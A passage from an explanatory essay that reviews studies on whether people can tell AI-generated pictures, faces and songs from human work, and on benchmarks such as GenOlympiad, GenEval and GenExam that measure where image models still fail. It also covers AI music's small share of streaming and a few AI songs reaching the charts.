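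Telling people that AI made a picture lowers their opinion of it. In the experiments that Chen and colleagues review, participants who believed a painting was by AI liked it less and found it less beautiful, profound and valuable than those who saw it with a human label. This happened even when participants said they couldn't tell the two kinds of work apart. In another experiment, viewers rated an image without knowing its origin, then lowered their rating when they learned that AI had made it. Gajewska describes a similar 2020 result from Ragot, Martin and Cojean, whose participants rated paintings with a human label higher for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning. The effects were small, but the pictures were the same, so the label must have caused them.

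A win in a blind preference test is therefore weak evidence of how a picture will fare with a buyer who knows its origin. People who pay for art may care about the effort behind it or the person who made it, and a better image model can't supply either. Caring about these things can be reasonable, just as it can be reasonable to prefer a letter from a friend to a better-written one from a stranger.

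### Faces and photographs

Realistic faces reached parity before most kinds of art, and without text-to-image models. The early systems were generative adversarial networks, or GANs. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* explains that one network in a GAN generates faces and the other separates them from real ones, and that the generated faces look more real as training goes on. Training is thus a kind of detection test, with a program as the judge. A face on its own is also a narrow subject, and GAN users didn't have to produce a particular face.

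In 2022 Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid reported that people could not tell AI-generated faces from photographs and found them more trustworthy than real ones. In 2023 Elizabeth Miller and colleagues described "AI hyperrealism", in which viewers judge AI faces to be real more often than real faces. The effect was clearest for white faces. Miller's team suggested that generated faces look more average and more familiar than real ones, and that people wrongly take this as a sign that a face is real. The participants who made the most mistakes were also the most confident.

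Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, found that viewers could not reliably tell AI images from photographs of people they already knew. Familiar faces are a harder test for AI in one respect, because viewers can compare the picture with their memory of the person.

Two recent experiments gave very different results. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, December 2025) reported on a web game in which 165 people sorted pictures of men and women into real photographs and Midjourney version 7 images. They were right 54 percent of the time, recognising 52 percent of the AI images and 56 percent of the real ones. Playing again hardly helped. They took about seven seconds per image on average, and those who took longer did better. The share of correct answers ranged from 26 percent for the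 most deceptive image to 87 percent for the easiest.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, tested how well 1,664 people could tell AI portraits from real ones between August 2025 and January 2026. Average accuracy was 85.2 percent, and half the participants scored at least 90. The AI portraits came from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. Kim and Kim gave each model 70 real portraits, had it write a prompt to recreate each one, and then had it generate an image from that prompt. People on phones recognised 80 percent of the ChatGPT portraits as AI and 88 percent of the Imagen ones. Among phone users, accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points for every year of age, or 24 points between ages 20 and 60.

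Selection could explain most of the gap between the two experiments. Pavão ran every prompt several times and kept the most realistic image, on the grounds that people who post AI pictures do the same. Kim and Kim used one portrait from each model for each photograph and describe no such choice. As a simple illustration, suppose that 60 percent of a model's portraits are obvious to everyone and the other 40 percent are impossible to detect, so that viewers guess. Viewers will recognise 80 percent of the portraits, as Kim and Kim's participants did with ChatGPT on phones. If someone now makes n attempts and keeps an undetectable one whenever there is one, viewers will recognise

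50 + 50 × 0.6ⁿ percent

of the portraits that remain. With six attempts that is 52 percent, the same as in Pavão's game.

The match is partly luck, since the 60 percent is made up and the two experiments used different generators. The experiments also differed in that Kim and Kim gave everyone four practice portraits with the answers and took all their real photographs from one collection of faces, which may have made the AI portraits stand out as a group. But the calculation does show that a model's images can be easy to detect when people see its ordinary output and nearly undetectable when they see only its best, which is what someone trying to deceive them will show.

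Kim and Kim caution that the high scores in their study don't prove that people have become better at spotting AI images. More exposure may have helped, and people who said they frequently saw AI images scored higher. To find out, someone would have to test similar groups of people on the same pictures over several years.

### One system for every style

Image models are most clearly superhuman in their range. Ha and colleagues recruited 53 artists to cover seven styles, choosing specialists in each. Midjourney version 6 covered all seven by itself. The general public recognised exactly half of its pictures as AI, but also mistook 41 percent of the human works for AI.

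AI also makes images far faster and in far greater numbers than people can. In *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (8 September 2026), OpenAI reported that its users were making more than 3 billion images a week. By 4 November, when it announced a model 50 percent faster than the last, it had raised the figure to 4 billion. Matching that would take about 800 million illustrators, each finishing one picture per working day. Most of the 4 billion are presumably retries, jokes and small edits that nobody would have paid an illustrator for, so the comparison doesn't measure how much work AI has taken from people.

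The table gives the earliest result in these studies at or near chance (up to about 60 percent) for each style. Gajewska reports the 2020 landscape result from Ragot, Martin and Cojean, whose participants did much better on portrait paintings, scoring 69 percent.

| Style | Earliest test near chance | Generator | Correct answers | Parity or preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landscape paintings | Ragot, Martin and Cojean, 2020 | A system from 2020 or earlier | 53% | Parity |
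| Faces of strangers | Nightingale and Farid, 2022 | GAN | No reliable difference | Parity |
| Sketches | Ha and colleagues, 2024 | Five, including Midjourney 6 and DALL-E 3 | 55% | Near parity, for the general public only |
| Watercolours | Ha and colleagues, 2024 | The same five | 56% | Near parity, for the general public only |
| Oil and acrylic paintings | Ha and colleagues, 2024 | The same five | 57% | Near parity, for the general public only |
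| Renaissance, nineteenth-century, modern and digital art together | Astral Codex Ten, 2024 | Several, with pictures chosen by hand | 60% | Near parity, and a slight preference for AI |
| Familiar faces | Kramer and colleagues, 2025 | AI image generator | No reliable difference | Parity |
| Photographs of men and women | Pavão, 2025 | Midjourney 7, with images chosen by hand | 54% | Near parity |
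| Cartoons | None (64% in Ha and colleagues) | Five, including Midjourney 6 and DALL-E 3 | 64% | Neither |

Only Alexander's test gives any evidence that people prefer AI work, and the margin was 3.5 percentage points. Gajewska's students also rated the beauty of two AI pictures and two human ones, and the averages were almost equal. The evidence that AI pictures can pass for human work is therefore much stronger than the evidence that people prefer them.

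## Where the best image models still fail

Even the best image models of 2026 fail most of the time on demanding prompts. A benchmark can measure this because, unlike a blind test, it can check each picture against its prompt. In *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) tested more than 20 models on 801 such prompts. Google's Nano Banana Pro, the best text-to-image model, got 23.9 percent of them completely right, and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 got 14.9 percent.

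These prompts are much harder than the ones in Alexander's bet. While looking for prompts, Hu and colleagues tried one for a still life of exactly eight objects linked by eight relations, including an orange bottle behind a blue book and a pink eraser in a white bowl. GPT-Image-2, which OpenAI released in April 2026, drew it correctly, so they kept the prompt only as an example of what to avoid.

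### How the grading works

One GenOlympiad prompt asks for 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131. The highest possible total is 138, so most of the dice have to show sixes. A random throw of 23 dice would total 131 about once in 500 billion tries, so a model that draws natural-looking, random dice will fail. The arithmetic is easy, since sixteen sixes and seven fives make 96 + 35 = 131, and anyone who works that out first only has to draw those 23 dice.

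The grading has four steps:

1. A vision-language model, which is an AI that answers questions about pictures, answers easy questions such as whether the top faces of the dice are clearly visible. If any answer is no, the picture scores zero.
2. The grading program draws a box around each die, and the vision-language model checks whether the boxes are right. The program tries again if they aren't.
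3. The program records the position of each box and the number on the die, and an ordinary script counts the boxes and adds up the numbers.
4. On the strict score, the picture passes only if there are 23 dice and they add up to 131. The relaxed score gives partial credit, for instance for 23 dice with the wrong total.

For other prompts, the program draws different marks, such as a line extending a compass needle to check whether it meets the sun. Vision-language models need this help because they miscount too. On 117 questions of this kind, the grader agreed with people 68 percent of the time without boxes and lines, and 91.5 percent with them.

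The grader agreed with people on 95 percent of the 365 questions that Hu and colleagues checked, and when they disagreed, the grader was usually too harsh. It failed 13 of the 187 answers that people passed, but passed only 4 of the 178 that people failed. A typical prompt has 2.2 hard questions, so if the grader wrongly fails 7 percent of correct answers, and these errors are independent, a flawless picture will pass them all about 85 percent of the time. A perfect artist would then score about 85 on this test, so the models' scores should be compared with that figure instead of 100.

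When the program can't locate the objects after several attempts, it leaves the prompt out of that model's score. This happens more often with weak models, whose objects are harder to pick out, so the published scores may slightly overstate how well those models perform.

### Planning and drawing

The table gives the percentage of prompts each system got completely right. The last three columns involve two OpenAI language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

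| Ability, with an example | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-Image-2.5 | GPT-Image-2.5, prompt rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol, drawing by code | GPT-6 Astra, drawing by code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text (twelve lines that all end in "-ation") | 41.5 | 30.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 65.4 |
| Unstated results (dice that add up to 131) | 38.1 | 6.5 | 55.8 | 53.3 | 58.4 |
| Reversed expectations (the losing team celebrates) | 27.8 | 23.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 | 38.4 |
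| Symbols (circuits, molecules, sheet music) | 25.6 | 20.5 | 30.4 | 42.3 | 45.5 |
| Consistency across a picture (one character in several comic panels) | 24.4 | 9.8 | 27.2 | 28.4 | 30.0 |
| Quantity and precision (counts, angles, ruler readings) | 17.1 | 13.2 | 24.3 | 31.6 | 40.8 |
| Physics (water jets from different heights) | 13.1 | 8.1 | 25.0 | 27.7 | 25.6 |
| Space and 3D (three-point perspective) | 11.2 | 18.4 | 12.5 | 28.2 | 26.7 |
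| World knowledge (flags, time differences) | 10.5 | 6.8 | 17.8 | 26.0 | 27.5 |
| All prompts | 23.9 | 14.9 | 33.0 | 37.5 | 40.5 |

With partial credit, Nano Banana Pro scores 40.0 and GPT-Image-2.5 scores 29.6. Both models do best on text, which image models were notoriously bad at a few years ago. Nano Banana Pro does worst on world knowledge and space, and GPT-Image-2.5 does worst on unstated results and world knowledge.

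Each ability has only about 90 prompts, so differences of a few points don't mean much. When Hu and colleagues ran GPT-Image-2.5 a second time, its overall score barely changed, at 14.2, but its score for symbols fell by 7 points and its score for world knowledge rose by almost 5. It got the same score both times on 702 of the 801 prompts, so keeping the better of the two pictures would have raised the share of correct ones to at most about 21 percent, compared with 27 percent if the attempts had been independent.

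GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by writing a short program to draw the picture instead of generating the image directly. Hu and colleagues told it to do this and didn't let the program load images from elsewhere. Code is well suited to exact requests. To draw 23 dice, a program can repeat one drawing routine 23 times, and it can calculate the numbers on the faces before it draws anything.

The pictures drawn with code don't look as good. Another AI, GPT-4.1, rated aesthetic quality out of 10, and gave GPT-6 Astra's code-drawn pictures 4.61, compared with 5.08 for Nano Banana Pro and 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5, both leading image models. The gap is smaller than one might expect, and ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro, an ordinary image model, got only 4.62. But the ratings probably depend partly on how well a model handles strange prompts. The original Nano Banana got 2.99 here, though it scores above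 85 out of 100 on PRISM-Bench, the source of the rating method. On simpler subjects, the image models' pictures might look better than the code-drawn ones by a wider margin.

In the other experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts before GPT-Image-2.5 drew the pictures. The strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0 overall, and from 6.5 to 55.8 on unstated results. In the dice example, a rewriter can replace "add up to 131" with sixteen sixes and seven fives. PromptEnhancer-32B, a model built for rewriting prompts, raised the overall score only to 15.1, so the rewriter has to work out the answer rather than just add detail.

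Rewriting added 18 points without any change to the image model, so poor planning accounts for at least 18 of the 70 points, or about a quarter, that separate GPT-Image-2.5 from a perfect artist's score of 85. The true share is probably higher, because GPT-5.6 Sol must have made some bad plans too.

GPT-5.6 Sol also drew pictures by writing code, which allows a comparison of two drawing methods with the same planner. Overall, it scored only 4.5 points higher with code than with GPT-Image-2.5. The two methods scored within three points of each other on text, unstated results, reversed expectations, consistency and physics. Code scored 7 to 16 points higher on space, symbols and quantity, presumably because a program, unlike a paragraph of instructions, can specify exact coordinates. It also scored higher on world knowledge, but there it had the advantage of a web search.

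So planning seems to be the bigger problem for most of these abilities, though drawing is a serious obstacle for geometry, notation and counting. The comparison is imperfect because it is hard to write code that draws a convincing hand. The language model also presumably never saw its own picture, because the instructions asked for one finished document. Neither experiment let a model check the prompt partway through a picture, as Alexander had suggested, but the gain from planning before drawing makes his idea more plausible.

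### Tests that models have nearly finished

Models have improved much faster on older benchmarks. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) tested models on 553 short prompts for one or two everyday objects, some specifying a colour, a position or a count from two to four. The best model got 61 percent right. No model got more than 15 percent on prompts that specified the positions of two objects, or more than 35 percent on prompts that gave two objects different colours. Hu and colleagues report that recent models scored about 90 percent overall by 2026. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated, meaning that the best systems score too high for it to tell them apart.

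The scores of 61 and 90 percent come from an automatic grader that has become less accurate over time. For *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) had people judge images that eight models made from the original prompts. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 2022, the automatic score was 2.4 points higher than the human score. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the original Nano Banana, it was 17.7 points lower, at 75.4 percent compared with 93.1. With rewritten prompts, people gave Gemini's images 96.7 percent.

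The main cause is that the object detector inside the grader was trained on ordinary photographs, in which dining tables are usually seen from above, with chairs or people around them. When a newer model drew a table differently, the detector labeled it a bench and the grader marked the picture wrong. The problem continued into 2026. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 pictures that the GenEval grader had failed and found that 190 met the prompt.

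Kamath and colleagues point out that papers often announce gains of two or three points on GenEval, far less than this error. The benchmark had been effectively saturated for more than a year while its published scores still seemed to leave room for progress. The same could happen to GenOlympiad, since its grader also relies on a vision-language model from 2025, and the grader's errors already lower an image's score more often than they raise it.

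Kamath and colleagues wrote 800 prompts to replace the GenEval benchmark. Each prompt has three to ten elements, which can be objects, properties, counts or relations. One of the longest describes seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants. By human judgment, the best model got 85.3 percent of the elements right, but it got every element right in only 35.8 percent of the prompts.

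Most of that gap comes from multiplying probabilities, as in the calculation for Marcus's stage scene. A model that gets 85.3 percent of the elements right, independently of one another, gets 62 percent of three-element prompts right and 20 percent of ten-element ones. The average over all prompt lengths is 38 percent, close to the observed 35.8. By the same calculation, the four newest models should average roughly 10 percent on ten-element prompts, but they scored close to zero, so crowded scenes seem to cause extra mistakes. The models handled objects and their properties well, and had most trouble with counts, positions and actions such as chasing.

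*GenExam* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests image models on 1,000 drawing questions in the style of college exams, in subjects from chemistry to music. Under its strict score, a picture passes only if every detail is right, so one wrong atom in a molecule fails it. Nano Banana Pro passed 70.2 percent of the questions, including 97.6 percent in history but only 55.6 percent in mathematics. Hu and colleagues later reported 74.6 percent for GPT-Image-2.

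Several models have taken both this exam and GenOlympiad. GPT-Image-1 is the image generator of GPT-4o, which won Alexander's bet.

| Model | Strict score on GenExam | Strict score on GenOlympiad |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 13.1 | 5.2 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 42.5 | 6.0 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 74.6 | 10.2 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 12.3 | 3.0 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 70.2 | 23.9 |

Between GPT-Image-1 and GPT-Image-2, OpenAI's score rose by more than 60 points on one test but by 5 on the other, so someone looking only at the second test would see little progress.

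Much of the difference comes from how Hu and colleagues chose their prompts. They started with about 1,600 ideas, most of them from the language model Claude Opus 5, and tested prompts on five image models, including GPT-Image-1.5 and GPT-Image-2. They threw out any prompt on which three or more of the five models got full marks. They kept the rest only if the average score was below 35, or below 60 with at least one model scoring zero. This filter removed most of what models had learned to do by mid-2026, so the low scores are partly a result of it. Hu and colleagues say that the scores don't represent performance on easy prompts.

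The filter may also distort the ranking. Nano Banana Pro was not among the five models, and Hu and colleagues built their first examples around typical failures of GPT-Image-2, which GPT-Image-2.5 may well share. Nano Banana Pro is only in the middle of public rankings based on which pictures people prefer.

A third test shows how much scores depend on the choice of prompts. For *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026) took about 7,000 descriptions of real photographs and had a language model pick the 48 that looked hardest to draw. Nano Banana Pro scored 84.8 out of 100 on these, losing points mainly for miscounted objects and malformed shapes. The scoring gives generous partial credit. Asked for a car-shaped mailbox, another model, FLUX.2, drew one that wasn't shaped like a car but still scored 50 because the address,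 the colours and the four tyres were right. But Nano Banana Pro gets only 40 on GenOlympiad even with partial credit, so most of the gap must come from the prompts. Descriptions that a language model considers hard are evidently much easier than prompts that several image models have already failed.

GenOlympiad is most useful as a list of what was still hard for image models in mid-2026, and it may soon be out of date. OpenAI released Images 2.6 in November, too late for Hu and colleagues to include it.

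### Practical design work

*ImagenWorld* (Sani, Ku and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models from 2025 or earlier on 3,600 common requests, such as making a poster or a chart or slightly changing an existing picture. Three people rated each result. On a scale from 0 to 1, artworks and photographs averaged about 0.78, while screenshots and information graphics averaged about 0.55. GPT-Image-1, the best of the 14, reached about 0.9 on both artworks and photographs.

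Some graphics had mistakes that would matter to a client, such as pie charts whose percentages didn't add up to 100 and receipts whose totals didn't match the items. Editing was also harder than starting from nothing. GPT-Image-1 scored 0.91 when it made a picture from a written description and 0.82 when it changed an existing one. Two of the weaker models produced a completely new image in 17 percent of edits instead of changing the original, so someone who wanted only one object moved could lose the rest of the picture.

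Text and charts improved quickly after that. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on 1,000 prompts written with professional artists. GPT-Image-2 came first, scoring above 90 on graphic design and game design, and above 84 on text layout and information graphics. Alibaba made the benchmark and some of the models tested, but its best model came fifth.

Text may have improved so fast because training examples of it are easy to make. Sani and colleagues found that Alibaba's Qwen-Image, whose training included many synthetic pictures full of text, beat even OpenAI's model at textual graphics. That fits Marcus's argument that a company can fix a known weakness by making more training examples of it. Whether the improvement came from understanding or from practice doesn't matter to a client who needs a legible poster, but it matters for forecasting, because some weaknesses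 are much easier to produce examples for than others. A program can print any sentence in any typeface and label the picture with the exact text, but correct pictures of people wrestling are harder to produce on demand.

The models in Li and colleagues' test did worst on bodies and physical events. The best score by any model was 20.9 out of 100 for anatomy and 31.9 for physical logic. A picture gets 0 for a clear defect, 60 for a pass and 100 for excellence, so an average of 20.9 means that at most 35 percent of the pictures scored 60 or higher. The best model on anatomy therefore had a clear anatomical defect in at least 65 percent of the pictures that the judge checked for anatomy. By the same calculation, the best model on physical logic failed on at least 47 percent.

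This is hard to reconcile with the blind tests, in which people often can't tell AI pictures of people from photographs. Some of the difference must come from the subjects, since a portrait is easier to generate than a body in motion or two people embracing. The judge also matters, because it is an AI that Li and colleagues trained on the ratings of 80 art-school graduates. The graduates worked through a checklist of possible defects, which most viewers don't do. The judge's rankings of the 18 models correlate closely with those of human experts (0.92 for the Chinese prompts and 0.90 for the English), but it could still be too strict with every model.

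GenOlympiad supports at least the ranking of the weaknesses. It uses different prompts and a different grader, and the leading image models again do well on text and badly on physics.

### Is this below human level?

Hu and colleagues didn't measure how well humans would do, so we can't tell how far the score of 23.9 percent is from human level. Their 41 human participants only judged pictures. The other benchmarks in this section also rank only models, so the dice and anatomy results have no human score to compare with. Human pictures might also lose points, since artists make mistakes too, as the experts in the Chicago study noticed.

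The answer would also depend on which people took the test and how long they had. One prompt is for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun, which a child could draw correctly if the grader accepted a crude drawing. Other requests would be hard for a professional. One of the examples that Hu and colleagues wrote to guide the benchmark is an office with a bar chart on the wall showing how much of the picture is green, white, brown and blue. The chart is part of the picture, so an illustrator would have to measure the finished picture, correct the chart and measure again. A good illustrator would probably score well above 23.9 with a day for each prompt, a ruler and a search engine, but might finish almost none of the prompts with only a minute for each.

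The comparison is also unfair because Hu and colleagues chose prompts that image models had failed. Someone could build the opposite test from tasks that illustrators fail, such as painting one street in forty historical styles in one morning, and people would do badly. A fair comparison would draw prompts from what clients ask for, give illustrators and models the same access to reference material, and report how long each took. Until someone does this, "below human level" is a reasonable guess about how image models perform on careful, exact work with no time limit, but it doesn't describe them well in general.

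The benchmarks also barely measure variety, because they grade pictures one at a time. A model that answered every request for a sleeping cat with the same pose in the same light would not lose points for it. Li and colleagues count originality as part of creative work, but they still give their judge only one picture and its prompt. The closest these tests come to evidence on variety is a remark by Sani and colleagues that models sometimes produced near-copies of the reference pictures they were given.

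Better accuracy might even reduce variety, as stronger guidance towards the prompt does in a diffusion model. To compare models with artists, researchers could give one loose brief to a hundred illustrators, run it a hundred times through one model, and measure how much the pictures in each group differ. A group of illustrators is the right comparison if a few models now make pictures that thousands of different people would once have drawn. It would still be a hard test for the model, because one illustrator asked for a hundred pictures would repeat ideas too.

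## Songs: hard to tell apart, little listened to

In 2020 computers could already make convincing photographs of faces, but they could barely generate singing. That April OpenAI released Jukebox, which produced songs several minutes long, with voices, directly as sound. Many earlier systems wrote only the notes and left the playing to software instruments, so they didn't have to produce a voice. Raw sound is much harder to generate than notes, as Dhariwal, Jun and colleagues explain in *Jukebox* (2020). A four-minute song at CD quality is about 10 million numbers, compared with about 3 million for a large picture, and the end of the song has to fit the beginning.

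Jukebox had three parts:

1. A compression model replaced recorded sound with tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. At the coarsest level, one token stood for 128 of the original numbers.
2. A second model learned from 1.2 million songs to predict these tokens in order. It could take an artist, a genre and a set of lyrics as instructions.
3. Two further models filled in the finer detail, and a decoder turned the tokens back into sound.

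The voices sang recognisable words when given lyrics, but mostly babbled otherwise. SiliconANGLE (2020) quotes OpenAI as admitting a "significant gap" between these songs and human music, partly because the choruses didn't repeat. This was probably because the second model could take in only about 24 seconds of music at once, and choruses are usually further apart than that. Jukebox was also slow. According to The Next Web (2020), it needed about nine hours for each minute of music, so a four-minute song took about a day and a half.

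Three years later, Google's MusicLM could follow a written description fairly well. In *MusicLM* (2023), listeners heard two ten-second clips and chose the one that better matched a caption. They chose MusicLM's clip over real music in 27 percent of comparisons. Listeners were told to ignore sound quality, so the result measures how well the clips fit their captions, not whether MusicLM's music was as good as real music.

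Suno, which appeared in 2023, and its competitor Udio turn a short description into a song with lyrics and singing. In an early test described in *SONICS* (2024), three human judges recognized 82 percent of the songs by Suno's version 3.5 as AI-generated, but only 23 percent of those by one version of Udio. The Suno songs often had mechanical-sounding vocals. A test with three judges is weak evidence, and people who assume that music is real will miss most AI songs however they sound. Still, the Udio result is an early sign that a model's songs could mostly pass as human.

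### What listeners can hear

The best-known figure comes from the French streaming service Deezer (2025). It hired the polling company Ipsos, which played three songs to 9,000 adults in eight countries in October 2025 and asked whether each was entirely AI-generated. Deezer announced that 97 percent had failed.

The announcement doesn't explain the scoring, but respondents presumably had to be right about all three songs. Guessing by coin toss would achieve that 12.5 percent of the time, so the respondents did much worse than chance. People who couldn't hear any difference would score about that badly if they called 80 percent of all songs human, since their chance of getting both AI songs and the human one right would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 3.2 percent. The survey may therefore show mainly that people assume a song is human unless something sounds wrong. It is also weak evidence about other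 kinds of music. According to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), all three samples were rock, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

A smaller experiment in Brazil is more informative. In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) asked people to listen to pairs of songs, one from Suno and one from Jamendo, a site for independent musicians. The researchers took the Suno songs from a Reddit forum where users share their work, rather than generating them, but the users presumably posted songs they liked. Each participant judged two random pairs and two pairs that sounded alike. The fifth pair was Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and a song that begins with a statement that it isn't human. The analysis covers the 308 people who recognised the Beethoven and knew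 none of the other songs.

When participants picked one song as the AI's, they were right 53 percent of the time for random pairs, which is no better than guessing. For similar pairs they were right 66 percent of the time, and 75 percent if the songs had lyrics. Similar pairs are probably easier because an odd voice stands out when two pop songs sound alike, whereas almost any difference between a metal song and a pop song could be a matter of style. Only the similar pairs included classical and ambient music, but without those two genres listeners were still right about 66 percent of the time. There were only ten similar pairs, too few to show in which genres AI songs are easiest to identify.

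A score of 66 percent on pairs corresponds to about 61 percent on single songs, by the formula that relates pairs to single pictures. That is almost exactly what Alexander's readers scored on art. But these percentages leave out 43 percent of the answers, in which participants said both songs were by AI, neither was, or they couldn't tell. If those answers are counted as wrong, participants were right 34 percent of the time.

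Musicians were better at telling the songs apart. In the main statistical model, the odds of a right answer were 3.5 times as high for people who had played an instrument for more than ten years as for those who had played for less than a year. That estimate is uncertain because most people who play for that long have also had lessons, which the model includes as a separate variable. In a simpler model that leaves out lessons, the ratio is 1.7, enough to raise a 50 percent chance of being right to 63 percent. Knowing about AI music services helped about as much as playing an instrument. Experience with AI images similarly helped people spot AI art.

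Musical training doesn't always help listeners tell AI music from human music. In *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, listeners with at least three years of conservatory-level study were close to chance at identifying AI-generated music and misjudged most of the human pieces. The AI music came from a small generator that imitated a personal style, so the result may not apply to Suno.

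In the same study, listeners' ratings of a piece were linked to who they thought had composed it, regardless of who actually had. They gave the rating and the guess together, so the study can't show whether one influenced the other.

### Preference and remaining flaws

Blind listeners can prefer AI music to human music, at least in short clips. *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (Grötschla, Solak and colleagues, 2025) compared music from 12 models with human-made Jamendo tracks that had the same descriptions. Listeners preferred Suno v3.5, Suno v3 and Udio to the human tracks.

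The researchers gave each source a strength, chosen so that the chance that listeners prefer source A to source B is

1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where a and b are the two strengths. Suno v3.5 has a strength of 1.18, Suno v3 has 0.96 and Udio has 0.58. If the strengths of all 13 sources average zero, as is usual with this method, the human tracks have a strength of about 0.50. Listeners would then prefer Suno v3.5 to the human musicians about 66 percent of the time, Suno v3 61 percent and Udio 52 percent. For Suno, that is a much clearer preference than anyone has found for AI pictures in the blind tests of art.

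But the test favored the AI models. Every clip was instrumental and lasted ten seconds, so listeners couldn't judge singing or whether a whole song held together. For longer tracks, the researchers used the passage with the most energy. The listeners were all between 18 and 34, and the human tracks were by independent artists rather than stars. The study shows that a 2024 model could make a more appealing ten seconds of instrumental music than a typical independent musician, but not whether people prefer whole AI songs.

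The voice still seems to be the weakest part of AI songs. *APEX* (2026), an attempt to predict which AI music people will prefer, attributes its trouble with sung tracks to flaws in AI singing. Participants in the Brazilian experiment complained of robotic voices, noise at the ends of words and lyrics that made no sense. They tended to answer correctly when they commented on the voice, the sound or the production. They often mentioned lyrics too, but Figueiredo and colleagues don't list lyrics among the cues that helped.

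*MUSEBENCH* (Guo, Bright and Liu, 2026) looked for flaws in more than 361,000 tracks, including songs from ten AI models. It found chord progressions that don't suit the style and passages that no performer could physically play. The second flaw resembles the bad anatomy in AI pictures, since in both cases the model has learned how the result looks or sounds without having a body.

Structure over several minutes was an obvious weakness of Jukebox, and listening tests rarely measure it. Figueiredo and colleagues used songs of 1.5 to 4 minutes, so even the shortest possible pair would take three minutes to hear. Participants spent an average of 2.98 minutes on each pair, so many can't have heard both songs to the end.

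Users now have more control over the separate parts of a song, if Suno's own account is right. Suno's *Introducing v6* (2026) says that they can change one word of a lyric, give only the chorus to a gospel choir, or isolate the guitar and build a new beat around it. A songwriter with a client needs this kind of control, as the café owner did when her teapot was on the wrong side. Suno also sells v6-wild, which is more varied but less predictable than the main model. *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Suno is retiring all its earlier models, including the ones in these listening tests.

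### Why the share of listening is so low

People don't stream AI songs much, at least on Deezer, even though the songs are hard to identify. The table combines figures from Deezer's 2025 announcement, TechCentral.ie (2026) and Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). The last column is the share of all streams that remains after removing the fraudulent ones.

| Date | AI tracks received per day | Share of new tracks | Share of streams | Fraud among those streams | Genuine AI share of all streams |
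|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | About 0.5% | Up to 70% | At least 0.15% |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 1–2% | 85% | About 0.15–0.3% |
| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | 1–3% | Up to 85% (2025 figure) | At least 0.15–0.45% |

In a typical fraud, someone uploads songs and has bots play them to collect royalties. They need many tracks and don't care whether anyone enjoys them. A Deezer researcher told Michigan Public (2025) that much of the music was essentially spam, though the company had wondered whether it was seeing a new musical scene or a change in young people's taste. Based on the last column, genuine listening may have tripled in a year or not grown at all.

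The low share still doesn't measure quality, because Deezer keeps the songs it detects out of its recommendations and its own playlists. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) gives this as the reason so few people hear them. Deezer also labels the songs, and 40 percent of streaming users in its survey said they would skip an entirely AI-generated song. Some would probably like it less even if they listened, although *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* reports that an AI label consistently hurts only some genres. New songs by unknown human musicians also compete with decades of famous music, usually without success.

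Some evidence comes from services that filter less. Deezer (2026) found that 43 percent of people who switched to it from other services already had AI songs in their playlists. One song is enough to count, so the share of AI songs in those playlists could still be small. If one song in 500 were by AI and people picked songs at random, 43 percent of those with 280 songs would have at least one. A fairer test of quality would be for a service to recommend new AI songs and new human songs equally often, without labels, and record how often people skip or save each kind.

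Deezer has a commercial interest here because it sells its detector to other companies. It says the program misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones, relying on traces that people usually can't hear. As with pictures, a program can tell AI songs from human ones long after most people lose the ability to.

### AI songs in the charts

A few AI songs have become hits. By August 2026 "Rubberz", by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin, had reached number 58 on the Billboard Hot 100, the main US singles chart. He and his producer deny that AI generated it. But Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated Hot* (2026) reports that a detector from Treblo, an AI music company, rated the song "very likely" to have been made with Treblo, and that one of the company's founders appeared to confirm this. The evidence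 is strong, though Treblo has a reason to want the credit.

The clearest case is "The Adult I Dreamed Of", by a South Korean AI music project called MEOMURU. The Korea Times' *AI-generated song's chart success draws mixed reactions* (2026) reports that the song reached number one on the Top 100 of Melon, the country's largest streaming platform, on 13 November 2026 and was still there a week later. Two experienced producers used Suno for the vocals, but people wrote the lyrics and planned and edited the song. Its success shows that a lot of people will play a song with an AI singer, whether or not they know or care. The critic Park Hee-a concluded from it that the public can no longer distinguish AI music from human music, but that doesn't quite follow, because the album description says that the vocals are AI-generated.

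Charts are also an extreme form of best-of-n selection. Deezer alone detected more than 42 million AI tracks between January 2025 and August 2026, so a handful of hits is very weak evidence about the rest. The same is true of human songs. Charts can also miss AI hits. In August 2026, Australia's recording industry association, ARIA, decided to remove AI-generated songs from its charts (Barnett, 2026, *AI generated music. Banned from the charts, but still in your playlist*).

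### How far songs were behind pictures

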